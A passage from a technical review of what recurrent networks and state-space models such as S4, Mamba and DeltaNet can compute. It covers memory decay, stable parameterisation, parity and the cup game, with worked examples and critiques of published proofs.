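so the total degree runs 1, 3, 6 instead of 1, 2, 3. Lizaire and colleagues prove that an extra layer always allows polynomials that the shallower network can't compute. Extra width can't compensate, because the maximum degree doesn't depend on it.

They state that the maximum degree grows exponentially with depth, but their proofs don't establish this. One proof gives an upper limit of T^L after T steps, and another shows that the highest power of x_1 at the second step is L, which grows only linearly. The exact maximum follows from the update rule. The degree of a product is the sum of the degrees of its factors, so the degree at step T in layer L is the degree at step T − 1 in the same layer plus the degree at step T in the layer below. This gives the binomial coefficient "T + L − 1 choose L", which is polynomial in the depth for a fixed sequence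 length. For ten steps, the degree is 10 with one layer, 55 with two, 715 with four and 24,310 with eight, compared with an upper limit of 100 million for eight.

Lizaire and colleagues suggest that the result can help us understand LSTMs and Mamba, which also multiply signals. The degree count doesn't apply to those networks, because their gates use non-polynomial functions. On Tiny Shakespeare, a more efficient version of the second-order network did better with two layers than with one, but no better with four than with two, though it hadn't been tuned carefully. Lizaire and colleagues also prove that nonlinear functions between layers can't in general replace these products, which matters for state tracking.

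Depth can also help when storage isn't the obstacle. In *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs*, Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) study a task in which the network reads a starting item and then a series of lookup tables, looking up each result in the next table. An ordinary program needs to remember little more than the current item. Yet they prove that an input-dependent linear recurrence with L layers can't handle L + 3 tables of N entries unless the square of its state size times its precision grows at least in proportion to N/L³. With one more layer than tables, a single state number per layer is enough, at a precision that grows only as log N. That construction allows arbitrary functions between layers, so it doesn't show that S4 or Mamba could learn the task.

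## Which long-range dependencies can a recurrent network approximate?

A delay line reproduces one past input exactly, but many targets depend on the whole past, with weights that fade as the inputs get older. The level of a river, for example, depends more on yesterday's rain than on last month's. Whether a recurrent network can approximate such a target robustly depends mainly on how fast the weights fade. This holds for linear networks and, with some restrictions, for tanh networks.

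### Approximating a kernel with exponentials

The theory of Li and colleagues covers linear targets in continuous time. The target must be continuous, ignore future inputs, treat all moments alike and not react to an input that lasts for no time at all. Every such target has the form

y(t) = ∫₀^∞ ρ(s) x(t − s) ds

where the kernel ρ(s) is the weight on the input from s time units ago, and the area under |ρ| is finite. The kernel of a linear network, cᵀe^(Ws)U, is usually a sum of one exponential per unit, so the task is to approximate ρ with exponentials. If the inputs stay between −1 and 1, the largest possible error in the output is the area between the two kernels.

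Li and colleagues prove that enough units can make this error as small as desired. Writing u = e^(−s) turns e^(−s), e^(−2s) and e^(−3s) into u, u² and u³, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval. A second theorem gives a rate. If ρ and its first α derivatives decay faster than e^(−βs), a network with m units can achieve an error of at most

C γ / (β m^α)

where γ measures the size of ρ and its derivatives, and C depends only on α.

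The rate theorem covers the first of these two kernels but not the second:

| Age of input, s | e^(−s) | (1 + s)^(−1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.00099 |

A single hidden unit reproduces the kernel e^(−s) exactly, and 99 per cent of that kernel's area lies within the last 4.6 time units. For the power law (1 + s)^(−1.5), 99 per cent of the area covers almost 10,000 time units, and no β satisfies the theorem's condition. Li and colleagues therefore cut the kernel off at some time and approximate the part before the cutoff. For a kernel that falls as s^(−(1+ω)), this takes on the order of ω ε^(−1/ω) hidden units to reach an error of ε. With ω = 0.5, reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many hidden units. Li and colleagues named this difficulty the curse of memory.

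The estimate is only an upper limit, and a far smaller network is enough. The power law is a continuous mixture of exponentials e^(−rs), with rates r that extend down to zero. Thirteen of these exponentials, with rates e^k for the whole numbers k from −10 to 2 and weights proportional to r^1.5 e^(−r), match the kernel to within 1 per cent of its total area. *The Cost of Long Memory* (Song, 2026) proves that, for power-law targets in discrete time, the number of modes needed for an extra squared forecasting error of τ grows only as log²(1/τ), and that no linear state can improve on this rate. Reducing the error from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ therefore takes about four times as many modes.

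The main obstacle is how slowly some of the modes must decay, rather than the number of units. The slowest of the thirteen modes has a rate of 0.000045, which is very close to zero, where a mode stops decaying.

Li and colleagues' inverse theorem applies when ever wider networks with bounded weights approximate a kernel and its derivatives. If the real parts of all the networks' eigenvalues stay below −β, the kernel must decay faster than e^(−βs). Approximating a power-law kernel in this way would therefore require the real parts of some eigenvalues to approach zero.

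A chain of units can retain an input for longer than its eigenvalues suggest, so this conclusion is not quite right as stated, though it does hold for normal matrices. Suppose each unit in a chain decays at rate 1 and feeds the next with weight 1, and unit k has a readout weight of k^(−1.5). As the chain gets longer, its kernel converges to one that falls as s^(−1.5), even though every eigenvalue is −1 and the weights are bounded.

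### What small errors in the weights do

*Inverse Approximation Theory for Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and Li, 2023) gives a criterion that covers both the slow modes and the chain. It depends on how much worse an approximation gets when the weights are slightly wrong. Let E_m(β) be the largest error that a network of width m can make after each of its weight matrices and vectors has changed by at most β in norm, and let E(β) be the limit of these errors as m grows. The approximation is stable if E(0) = 0 and E is continuous from 0 up to some positive β₀. An unstable approximation would be hard for gradient descent to find, since training moves the weights in small but finite steps.

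Adding β to every diagonal entry of W in a linear network multiplies the network's kernel by e^(βs). So as the original networks' kernels approach ρ(s), the changed networks' kernels approach e^(βs) ρ(s). For the power law, that function has infinite area for every positive β, so the error of the changed networks grows without limit as they get wider. For e^(−s), the area remains finite as long as β is below 1.

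This calculation requires no assumption about eigenvectors. In the thirteen-exponential network, a β of 0.001 is enough to make the slowest modes grow. In the chain, no mode grows, but a β of 0.1 makes the peak response of the hundredth unit about 34,000 times as large.

### The same limit in tanh networks

Wang and colleagues prove that the exponential limit also applies to tanh networks, which the linear result alone can't establish. Their networks follow

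dh/dt = σ(W h + U x + b), y = cᵀh

where σ is tanh or hardtanh, a function that is exactly linear up to a cut-off. A nonlinear target has no kernel, so they define its memory through its response to a step. The input is 0 before time 0 and x from then on, and

M(t) = sup over x ≠ 0 of |dy/dt| / |x|

is the memory function. For a linear target with a single input, it equals |ρ(t)|.

The theorem assumes that the target is continuous and bounded relative to its input, and that M(t) tends to zero. It also assumes that networks with bounded weights stably approximate both the target's output and the output's rate of change, and that the memory functions of the perturbed networks decay uniformly. Under these assumptions, e^(βt) M(t) tends to zero for every β below β₀, so the target's memory must decay exponentially even when the recurrence has a saturating nonlinearity.

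The proof follows the velocity of the state, v = dh/dt, instead of the state itself. After the step, the input is constant. Since v = tanh(W h + U x + b) and the slope of tanh is 1 − tanh², each unit's velocity changes at the rate

dv_i/dt = (1 − v_i²) (W v)_i

which is almost linear when v is small. The state can be far from zero at that point, because only its rate of change has to be small.

Next, the decaying memory of the perturbed networks makes v converge to zero. By the Hartman–Grobman theorem, a small v would grow if adding β to the diagonal of W produced an eigenvalue with a positive real part. The eigenvalues of the original W must therefore have real parts of at most −β₀. Wang and colleagues use an energy-like function to control the v² term and deduce that v decays at almost this rate in every network, so the target's memory also decays.

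The last deduction has a gap because it treats the eigenvectors of W as orthogonal, so the proof as written covers only normal matrices. The uniform-decay assumption looks strong enough to close the gap, at least for networks without biases, because these respond almost linearly to very small steps and the calculation with e^(βs) then applies.

Wang and colleagues fitted linear networks to the kernels 0.9^t and (1 + t)^(−1.1), then randomly disturbed the weights. As the networks grew wider, the size of the disturbance they could withstand stayed the same for the first kernel but shrank for the second. It also shrank for tanh networks trained on a target with the kernel (1 + t)^(−1.5). Training these tanh networks took about 1,000 passes through the data instead of the usual ten, a slowdown that a separate theory addresses.

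Another experiment used random networks of 256 units as targets and kept only the targets that other networks could approximate stably. All of those had exponentially decaying memory. The experiments covered at most 100 time units and tried between three and ten random disturbances of each size, so they illustrate the theorem but don't test the worst possible disturbances or memory beyond 100 time units.

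Song derives a similar bound with a more direct argument that also covers some gated networks. Suppose that each update shrinks the difference between any two states to at most r times its previous size, where r < 1. A small change to an input j steps ago can then alter the output by at most a constant times r^j. This holds however nonlinear the update is, and adding width doesn't loosen the bound if the sensitivity to inputs and the readout stay bounded. For a target whose weights fall as j^(−1.5), the squared error is at least of order δ², up to logarithmic factors, where δ = −log r, so reducing this lower bound a hundredfold requires a δ about ten times smaller.

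To test this, Song trained diagonal linear and gated recurrent models of different widths while holding r fixed. At the largest width, the linear model left 0.0007 per cent of the variance unexplained for an exponential target that decayed at the rate r, 1.1 per cent for a power law, and 4.5 per cent for an exponential that decayed more slowly than r. Targets that decay more slowly than the network are therefore hard to approximate, whether or not they are power laws. As r moved towards 1, the linear model kept improving but the gated one stopped, so being close to the stability boundary is necessary but not sufficient for approximating these targets.

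### Why a latch escapes the theorem

A latch can hold one bit forever, which seems to contradict the exponential limit. One example is the tanh unit h_t = tanh(1.5 h_{t−1} + x_t), which has an unstable resting state at zero. Even a tiny positive input moves it from zero towards 0.86.

Whether the theorem covers this unit depends on its memory function M(t), with the change in output per time step replacing dy/dt. For a small step input of size x, the state at first follows 2x(1.5^t − 1), so its change at time t, divided by x, is 1.5^(t−1). Making x smaller keeps this formula accurate for longer, without limit. Since M(t) is a supremum over all input sizes, it grows at least as fast as 1.5^(t−1).

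Each response eventually settles, but this takes longer for smaller inputs. The unit passes half of its final value at time step 14 for an input step of 0.001, at time step 31 for 10⁻⁶ and at time step 48 for 10⁻⁹. *StableSSM* (Wang and Li, 2023) uses a slightly different memory function, which divides by |x| + 1. This prevents the growth but doesn't produce decay, because for every large t, some tiny input step makes the unit jump by about 0.14 at time step t.

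The latch therefore violates the decaying-memory hypothesis, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It also violates continuity, since an arbitrarily weak input, applied for long enough, moves the output to 0.86.

A latch that rests in a stable state and switches only above some threshold doesn't meet the hypothesis for exponential decay either. For any time t, two step inputs, one just below the threshold and one just above it, can produce almost the same output up to t if both are close enough to the threshold. The outputs eventually settle at different values, so at least one must cover about half of the gap between those values after t. If M decayed exponentially, the movement left after t would shrink to zero as t grows.

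For nonlinear systems, M measures how long the output keeps changing after a step, not how much the system retains. For example, a latch that has settled still retains its bit, although its output no longer changes.

The networks in the theorem can't form such a latch either. They rest only where W h + U x + b = 0, so, like linear networks, they can't have two isolated resting states. In the more usual tanh network, the units can rest in saturation, which makes the latch possible. Decaying memory is a restriction even within the theorem's class of networks, because some of them lack it. Wang and colleagues give tanh examples in an appendix, although they argue in a remark in the same paper that all of their networks have decaying memory.

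The latch is also robust, since lowering its recurrent weight from 1.5 to 1.4 moves the resting states only from ±0.86 to ±0.81. A tanh network can therefore store a bit indefinitely without finely tuned weights. The theorem rules out only stable approximation of targets whose response decays to zero more slowly than any exponential.

### LSTMs and GRUs

Wang and colleagues write that their method extends to gated networks, but they only sketch the GRU case in an appendix and don't work out the LSTM. They linearise the GRU around a state of zero, which is a resting state if the candidate's bias is zero. After a step input, however, that bias includes the input's contribution. For most inputs the network therefore rests at a nonzero state, possibly one of several, and they don't address those cases. A GRU or LSTM that has learned to latch would violate the decaying-memory hypothesis in any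 case.

In the appendix, Wang and colleagues also measured the memory functions of bidirectional LSTMs trained to classify film reviews by sentiment, feeding them the same word repeatedly. The memory function decayed exponentially for "good" and "bad", but for "ha" it was more complicated and didn't decay fast. A gated network recomputes its gates for each input, so it may forget one input at a very different rate from another.

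### Changing how the network stores its eigenvalues

Wang and Li prove that the exponential limit still holds for stacks of linear recurrences with nonlinearities between layers, when the eigenvalues are learned directly. If a stack of ℓ such layers stably approximates a target, the target's memory function is at most a polynomial of degree ℓ − 1 times e^(−βt).

The instability arises because a small change in a weight can make a slow mode's decay rate negative, so that the mode grows. A different parameterisation prevents this. In the thirteen-exponential network, let the trained weight be w and the decay rate e^w, so that the weights are the whole numbers from −10 to 2. Changing w by 0.1 then changes each rate by about 10 per cent and can never make it negative. The area under each exponential changes by at most 10.5 per cent. If training adjusted the rates directly, a change of 0.1 could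 turn eight of the thirteen modes into growing ones.

Wang and Li call a parameterisation stable if changing w by at most β changes a mode's response by at most some fraction of its area, where that fraction depends only on β and goes to zero as β does. For the rate e^w, the fraction is e^β − 1. The softplus rate, log(1 + e^w), is also stable. The Linear Recurrent Unit uses the discrete-time version of the exponential form. An LSTM's forget gate has a related property, since a sigmoid keeps it below 1 whatever its bias, but the state can still feed back through other weights.

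For a full matrix, Wang and colleagues suggest W = −e^M, where e^M is the matrix exponential of a trained matrix M. This guarantees stability only if the eigenvalues of M are real or have small imaginary parts. For example, if M has an eigenvalue with imaginary part π, then W has a positive eigenvalue.

Wang and Li prove that stable parameterisation allows the stable approximation of any well-behaved linear target, but they allow changes only to the recurrent weights. A small change to a readout weight can still cause a large error. In the example, adding 0.1 to the readout weight of the slowest mode adds a response with an area of about 2,200, while the target's total area is 2. Multiplying the input to each mode by its own rate e^w would reduce the added area to 0.1. The input scaling in the Linear Recurrent Unit would also reduce it.

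In practice, the choice of parameterisation can determine whether a network trains. Wang and Li trained models to classify handwritten digits at a range of learning rates. The model that learned its eigenvalues directly never did better than guessing, and its training broke down at learning rates of 0.005 and above. At 0.005, the models with exponential and softplus parameterisations reached a test loss of 0.024, compared with 2.30 for guessing.

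None of this enlarges the set of functions a network can represent. The sum of the thirteen exponentials stays within 10 per cent of the power law for about 10,000 time units and eventually decays exponentially.

### Storing the sequence, then computing

Linear recurrences can also approximate nonlinear targets if a nonlinear function follows them and the sequence length is fixed. *Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* proves this by using the recurrence to store the whole sequence without loss and a feedforward network to compute the output from the state.

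Two linear units can store two inputs, x₁ and x₂. If their recurrent factors are 0.5 and 0.9, their final states are 0.5x₁ + x₂ and 0.9x₁ + x₂. The difference between these states, divided by 0.4, is x₁, and subtracting 0.5x₁ from the first state gives x₂. More generally, L units with distinct recurrent factors (eigenvalues) can store any L numbers, because the matrix that maps inputs to states (a Vandermonde matrix) is invertible. One more unit, with a factor of 1 and a constant input, counts the steps. The feedforward network can use this count to compute a different function at each position.

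A continuous recurrent network needs at least L units to handle L unrestricted real inputs, by the Borsuk–Ulam argument. About P units are enough if every possible sequence is a combination of P basic patterns. The feedforward network needs on the order of L/ε² hidden units for an error of ε, and more if recovering the inputs from the state requires strong magnification.

How much the recovery magnifies small errors depends on the eigenvalues. If they are real, the magnification grows exponentially with the number of units. If they are complex and evenly spaced around the unit circle, errors aren't magnified, and the state is a Fourier transform of the sequence. But N such eigenvalues all satisfy λ^N = 1, so inputs N steps apart affect the state in the same way. If the sequence is longer than N, the state contains only the sum of those inputs.

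Trained networks often need less width than the worst case requires. A recurrence of 256 units with a linear decoder reconstructed 784-pixel images almost perfectly. In another experiment, a recurrence of 128 units followed by a small feedforward network imitated a nonlinear model of protein signalling over 2,048 steps of smooth input. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and the paper leaves the finite-precision case open.

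*State-space Models with Layer-wise Nonlinearity are Universal Approximators with Exponential Decaying Memory* builds a universal network from five layers. It relies on the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which rewrites any continuous function of T inputs as

f(x₁, …, x_T) = Σ_q Φ(Σ_p b_p φ(x_p + qa) + c_q)

with q running from 0 to 2T. Two layers approximate the function φ at each time step, a third computes the weighted sum over time, and the last two approximate Φ. Here too, the number of units grows in proportion to the sequence length.

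The same paper gives a second construction whose width doesn't depend explicitly on T. It uses a Volterra series, the counterpart of a Taylor series for functions of a whole sequence. The terms of the series are weighted products of past inputs, and multiplying the outputs of several linear recurrences produces such terms. The construction requires a target that applies the same rule at every moment, and the paper doesn't estimate how many units a particular target needs.

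Recurrent networks can be universal approximators at a fixed sequence length even if their memory decays exponentially. The paper also proves that any stable stack with smooth enough nonlinearities between its layers has an exponentially decaying memory function. This decay need not matter over T steps, because a mode with a time constant much longer than T barely decays in that time. Longer sequences may need slower modes or more units. The theorems therefore provide a suitable network for each length, but they don't show that one network can track a changing state at every length.

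## Can a linear recurrence track a changing state?

State tracking means following a situation that each input can change. In the simplest case, a light is initially off, an input of 1 flips its switch, and an input of 0 does nothing. The light is on whenever the number of 1s so far is odd, so tracking the light means computing the parity of that number.

The cup game is harder than parity. A ball sits under one of five cups in a row, each input names two positions whose cups are swapped, and the network must report where the ball is. If the ball starts at position 1, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 moves it to position 3, while the same swaps in the opposite order move it to position 2. Because the order matters, the network can't locate the ball by counting swaps the way it can compute parity by counting 1s.

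A finite automaton can do both tasks. It has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input. The light has two states, the ball has five, and the full arrangement of the cups has 120. A set of sequences that a finite automaton can recognize is called a regular language.

Tasks that look less artificial also contain the cup game. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill and colleagues give a series of twelve chess moves that swaps two pieces and leaves the rest where they were. Any network that can follow a chess game from a list of start and end squares can therefore play the cup game. *M²RNN* (2026) puts evaluating computer programs in the same category, since a line of code can swap the values of two variables.

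### Two classes of parallel computation

Complexity theorists measure how well a task can run in parallel by imagining a circuit of simple logic gates that work in rounds. All the gates in a round act at once, using the results of earlier rounds.

The class **TC0** contains the tasks that circuits can do with a fixed number of layers of gates, however long the input. Each gate can take any number of earlier results as input and tests whether at least k of them are 1. The number of gates can grow at most polynomially with the input length.

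Parity is in TC0. For 20 inputs, the first round uses 20 gates, and gate k tests whether at least k inputs are 1. If exactly c inputs are 1, gates 1 to c output 1 and the others output 0. The alternating sum (gate 1 minus gate 2 plus gate 3, and so on) is 1 if c is odd and 0 if c is even, so one gate in a second round can compute parity by testing whether the sum is at least 1. Longer inputs need more gates but still only two rounds.

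In the class **NC1**, each gate takes only two earlier results as input, but the number of rounds may grow as the logarithm of the input's length. The cup game is in NC1 because we can merge swaps in pairs, as the parallel scan does with steps. The cups have only 120 rearrangements, so each merge is a lookup in a fixed table.

Every task in TC0 is also in NC1. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the cup game with five cups is as hard as any task in NC1, so a TC0 circuit for it would make the two classes equal. His proof does not work for four or fewer cups, because their rearrangements break down into stages of modular counting, which threshold gates can handle. Most researchers believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but the 2026 paper *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* by Merrill and colleagues still describes this as an open question.

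### The limit on S4 and Mamba

In 2024, Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba can't solve any problem outside TC0. Threshold circuits can add all the terms of the unrolled state in a fixed number of layers, so the result depends on whether they can also compute the matrix product in each term.

In S4 all the matrices are the same, so each product is a power of A, which a threshold circuit can compute in a fixed number of rounds. In Mamba the matrices differ but are diagonal, so each product reduces to one product of numbers per unit, and threshold circuits can compute these in a fixed number of rounds too. The nonlinear functions between layers act on each position separately and add only a fixed number of rounds. A network with a fixed number of such layers is therefore in TC0. If TC0 and NC1 differ, such a network can't solve the cup game for arbitrarily many swaps.

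The proof assumes that each number's bit count grows as the logarithm of the sequence length. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) extends the result to numbers whose bit count grows as any polynomial in the length, and to states whose size grows in proportion to the length. Gu and colleagues' earlier argument that linear layers can simulate any nonlinear recurrence allows an unlimited number of layers, as Merrill and colleagues point out.

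The limit doesn't carry over to nonlinear recurrences. A single layer that applies a threshold inside its update can follow any finite automaton, using a construction that dates to Marvin Minsky in 1954. One version for the cup game has a unit for each combination of a ball position and a swap, which makes 5 × 10 = 50 units. The unit for "ball at 2, swap 2 and 3" adds up the previous values of the units whose swap would have put the ball at 2, which gives 1 or 0. It then adds 1 if the current input is the swap of 2 and 3, and switches on if the total exceeds 1.5. The threshold combines the old state with the input and resets every unit to exactly 0 or 1, so small errors don't build up. A steep tanh works almost as well.

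Merrill and colleagues tested this on three tasks, each with 60 possible operations. The first used the 60 rearrangements of five cups that take an even number of swaps, and tracking these is as hard as any problem in NC1. The second used operations whose order also matters, but tracking them is a problem in TC0. The third was addition modulo 60. For each sequence length, they looked for the smallest number of layers that gave more than 90 per cent accuracy. An ordinary nonlinear recurrent network needed one layer for all three tasks at every length. S4, Mamba and a transformer needed more layers for longer sequences on the two tasks where order matters.

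The theorem doesn't explain why they did poorly on the second task, which is in TC0. The experiment doesn't show whether these networks can't solve some problems in TC0, including this one, or whether a solution exists and training fails to find it.

### One matrix for each swap

Linearity in the state isn't what stops S4 and Mamba. The cup game is easy for a linear recurrence if each input can select a matrix that mixes the units. Let the state be five numbers, with a 1 at the ball's position and 0 elsewhere, and let each swap select the matrix that exchanges the two corresponding entries:

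h_t = A(x_t) h_{t-1}

Merrill and colleagues extend this to every finite automaton. For each input, the matrix has a single 1 in column j, in the row for the state that follows state j. One layer is enough, and a scan can still compute the recurrence in parallel. The proof for S4 and Mamba doesn't apply because there is no known way to multiply many matrices of this kind in a fixed number of rounds. A one-layer network of this type learned all three tasks in the paper.

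Second-order networks without activations or additive terms are equivalent to weighted finite automata, a fact that Lizaire and colleagues draw on. An ordinary automaton is in one state at a time, whereas a weighted automaton keeps a number for every state and multiplies this list of numbers by a matrix that depends on the input. The weights let it compute quantities that no finite table can hold. For example, suppose the list is (v, 1) and each input bit b replaces v with 2v + b. Starting from v = 0, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 give v = 1, 2, 5 and 11, the value of the binary number read so far.

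What a linear recurrence can compute still depends on the form of its matrices. Merrill and colleagues prove in a 2026 paper that linear recurrences can solve only problems in NC1 if each column of the matrix has at most one nonzero entry. DeltaNet and the recurrent language model RWKV-7 can solve some problems in a class that probably extends slightly beyond NC1.

### Parity with a multiplier of −1

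Parity is in TC0, so the limit on S4 and Mamba doesn't rule it out. Mamba and the original DeltaNet still fail at it. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) traces the failure to their eigenvalues, which both designs restrict to between 0 and 1.

A linear recurrence can compute parity in two ways. It can count the 1s and leave the readout to decide whether the total is odd. After t steps the count may need as many as log₂(t + 1) bits, and the readout has to learn a function that switches back and forth at every whole number. Alternatively, the recurrence can store only the answer:

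h_t = h_{t-1} for an input of 0

h_t = −h_{t-1} + 1 for an input of 1

Starting from 0, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 give running parities of 1, 1, 0, 1. A recurrence that computes them this way stores only one bit, however long the input, but it needs a multiplier of −1.

With a fixed number of bits, a linear recurrent network can compute parity only if at least one layer has a negative or complex eigenvalue. Suppose a network without one receives only 1s, and one unit has a multiplier of 0.9. The unit's state climbs towards 10 and stops changing once it is within rounding error of that limit. The next layer then receives a constant input and settles in the same way, as does every layer above it. The output eventually becomes constant, while the correct answer continues to alternate. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) proved this result for diagonal matrices, and Grazzi and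 colleagues extended it to all matrices.

A network with fixed precision stores its state in a fixed number of bits, so it has only finitely many possible states and is a finite automaton. In *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026) find that such networks recognize only regular languages, while networks with unlimited precision can count without bound and recognize some languages that aren't regular.

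### Swapping two cups with a reflection

DeltaNet multiplies its state by I − β k kᵀ, where k is a vector of length 1. To see how this can swap two values a and b, take k = (1, −1)/√2, so that kᵀ picks out their difference. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, compare the matrices for β = 1 and β = 2. With a semicolon between rows, they are

I − k kᵀ = [½, ½; ½, ½]

I − 2k kᵀ = [0, 1; 1, 0]

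The first replaces a and b with their average. This erases the difference between them, and no later step can restore it. The second swaps a and b, which is a reflection with an eigenvalue of −1 along k.

The original DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, so it can shrink the difference but never reverse it. Grazzi and colleagues double β, so the eigenvalue along k ranges from 1 to −1. The recurrence remains stable because the eigenvalue's magnitude never exceeds 1. To swap two of five cups, k has 1/√2 and −1/√2 at their positions and 0 at the others, so one layer can follow any sequence of swaps.

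A single reflection can swap two cups, but moving three cups round in a circle takes two swaps, and rearranging all five can take four. If each step can apply several reflections, one layer can follow any automaton whose inputs are all reversible. With enough layers, such a network can follow any finite automaton at fixed precision, but the number of layers used in the proof can grow exponentially with the number of states.

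Mamba gains less from the wider range because its matrices are real and diagonal. Grazzi and colleagues prove that at fixed precision, a network with such matrices can't count modulo 3, even if negative entries are allowed. Counting modulo 3 requires a cycle of three states, and repeated multiplication by a real number can cycle through at most two. Rotating by a third of a full turn gives a cycle of three. Two successive reflections can produce that rotation, as can a complex entry in a diagonal matrix. But the product of diagonal matrices doesn't depend on their order, so complex entries alone don't solve the cup game, where the order of the swaps matters.

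### What the wider range changed in training

Grazzi and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. The table gives the best of three runs, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The sLSTM is a nonlinear relative of the LSTM.

| Network | Eigenvalue range | Parity | Modular arithmetic | Same, with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
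| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| sLSTM | not restricted | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.18 |

The results fit the theory well. With negative eigenvalues, both linear networks solve parity, but only DeltaNet, whose matrices mix units, comes close to solving modular arithmetic. Arithmetic with brackets isn't a regular language, so these theorems don't cover it. The comparison with the sLSTM is less certain, because Grazzi and colleagues could not reproduce the scores of 1.00 and 0.57 that its developers had reported on the two arithmetic tasks.

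They also trained networks on rearrangements of five items, mostly on sequences of 32 steps. When every input was a single swap or no change, a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task fully. With the original range, even a five-layer DeltaNet generalized only slightly beyond the training length. When inputs could be any of the 120 rearrangements, every network failed before reaching 30 steps. When each rearrangement was spread over four input symbols, DeltaNet could use four reflections for each one, and the five-layer version with the wider range remained accurate for about 50 rearrangements. Mamba did poorly in every version of the task.

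*Olmo Hybrid* uses the wider range in the recurrent layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters, while Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 keep the original range. At fixed precision, the recurrent layers of those three models therefore can't compute parity for inputs of every length on their own.

### Can nonlinearities between layers do the same job?

S4 has fixed matrices but can apply nonlinear functions between its layers. Lizaire and colleagues argue from their Theorem 5 that such functions can't replace products of inputs and states. According to the theorem, a one-layer second-order network can compute something that no network with fixed matrices and nonlinearity only between layers can, whatever its depth and width. They add that this holds for "arbitrarily complex nonlinearities" and apply it to parity.

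For parity, that claim is wrong. In their version of the task, the inputs are 1 or −1 and the target is the product of all the inputs so far. A linear unit can count the −1s:

s_t = s_{t-1} + (1 − x_t)/2

The product of the inputs is then cos(π s_t). For the inputs 1, −1, −1, −1, the count runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and the cosine runs 1, −1, 1, −1, which matches the running product. A fixed linear recurrence followed by one nonlinear function therefore computes parity for sequences of any length, as long as it has enough precision to hold the count.

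With unlimited precision, the same approach even solves the cup game. Number the ten possible swaps from 1 to 10 and let

h_t = 11 h_{t-1} + x_t.

After swaps 3, 7 and 1, the state is 441, and no other sequence of swaps produces that number. So there is a fixed function that maps each of these whole numbers to the ball's final position. The function can be continuous, since straight lines can join its values from one whole number to the next. But the state grows by about 3.5 bits with every swap, and the nonlinear function has to work out the ball's position from the entire sequence of swaps.

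The proof in the appendix relies on conditions that the main text omits. Each activation function must be continuous and have a continuous inverse, as tanh does. Cosine has no inverse because it takes the same value at 0 and 2π. The inputs must be arbitrary real vectors, since the proof compares the dimension of the input history with that of the state. If the inputs are only 1 and −1, a single real number can distinguish all histories of a given length, because there are finitely many. The readout must be linear, and the second-order network must have generic weights, meaning weights without special patterns such as the zeros that keep five parity tasks separate.

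With one layer and unrestricted real inputs, the result holds, and a simpler argument proves it for any nonlinear readout. If there are more inputs than numbers in the state, the inputs can be changed in some way that leaves the state the same. This generally changes the product of the inputs, so no function of the state can compute that product.

The proof has a gap where it extends to deeper networks. It assumes that the last layer's state must contain either the whole input history or an earlier value of the target along with every input since. For positive inputs, though, a network can take the logarithm of each input, add up the logarithms in a linear unit and apply the exponential function to the sum. The inputs 2, 3 and 4 give exactly 24, and the state holds only the logarithm of the current product. Both functions have continuous inverses on the ranges involved. The theorem may still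 hold for unrestricted inputs and tanh, but the appendix doesn't prove it. For the cup game, the TC0 result gives firmer support, though it depends on TC0 and NC1 being different.

Lizaire and colleagues also trained networks on five parity tasks at once, using 20-step sequences. Networks with tanh inside the recurrence learned the task with fewer than 20 units, even with one layer, and a linear second-order network needed only five units. Networks with tanh only between layers failed with one or two layers, but approached zero error with four or eight layers and more than 50 units per layer.

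They present this as confirmation of Theorem 5. It does show that multiplying the state by the input makes parity much easier to learn, but the theorem concerns arbitrary lengths, and the deeper networks succeeded at length 20. Two layers could also succeed at that length if they were wide enough, because 20 counting units, each with a steep tanh that switches at a different count, can reproduce the threshold circuit for parity. Five parity tasks would take 100 such units. The two-layer networks therefore failed because they were too narrow or were not trained successfully, not because of a general limit on layer-wise nonlinearity.

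### One length or every length

The limits on state tracking don't contradict the universality theorems, because the theorems allow a different network for each sequence length, while the limits apply to a single network used at every length. For parity, the threshold construction needs one unit per input, so a large enough network can handle any given length, but every network built this way eventually fails on longer sequences.

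Universality can require far more resources for the cup game. A network with fixed or diagonal matrices corresponds to a family of TC0 circuits if its number of layers is fixed and its size and precision grow polynomially with sequence length. If TC0 and NC1 differ even when designers may choose a different circuit for each length, then a universal network for the cup game must either add layers as the sequence gets longer or have size or precision that grows faster than any polynomial.

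Adding layers is more efficient. The first layer can use a delay line to fetch the previous swap, and a feedforward network can combine it with the current one. The second layer fetches the combined result from two steps earlier, the third from four steps earlier, and so on. After four layers, each position holds the combined effect of the last 16 swaps, and after 20 layers, it holds that of about the last million. The delay lines must grow in proportion to the sequence length, but the number of layers grows as its logarithm. A nonlinear recurrence, or a linear one with a reflection for each swap, needs one layer and a fixed number of units for any number of swaps.

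## What can a nonlinear recurrence compute that no linear one can?

Both kinds of recurrence can simulate any finite automaton, since an input-dependent linear recurrence can use a different matrix for each input symbol. They differ when the number of possible states grows with the length of the input. A nonlinear recurrence can compare its state with the new symbol and act on the result. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* uses a task about paths through a graph to prove that, if a long-standing conjecture holds, no linear recurrence of fixed size can do this for inputs of every length.

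### Following a path

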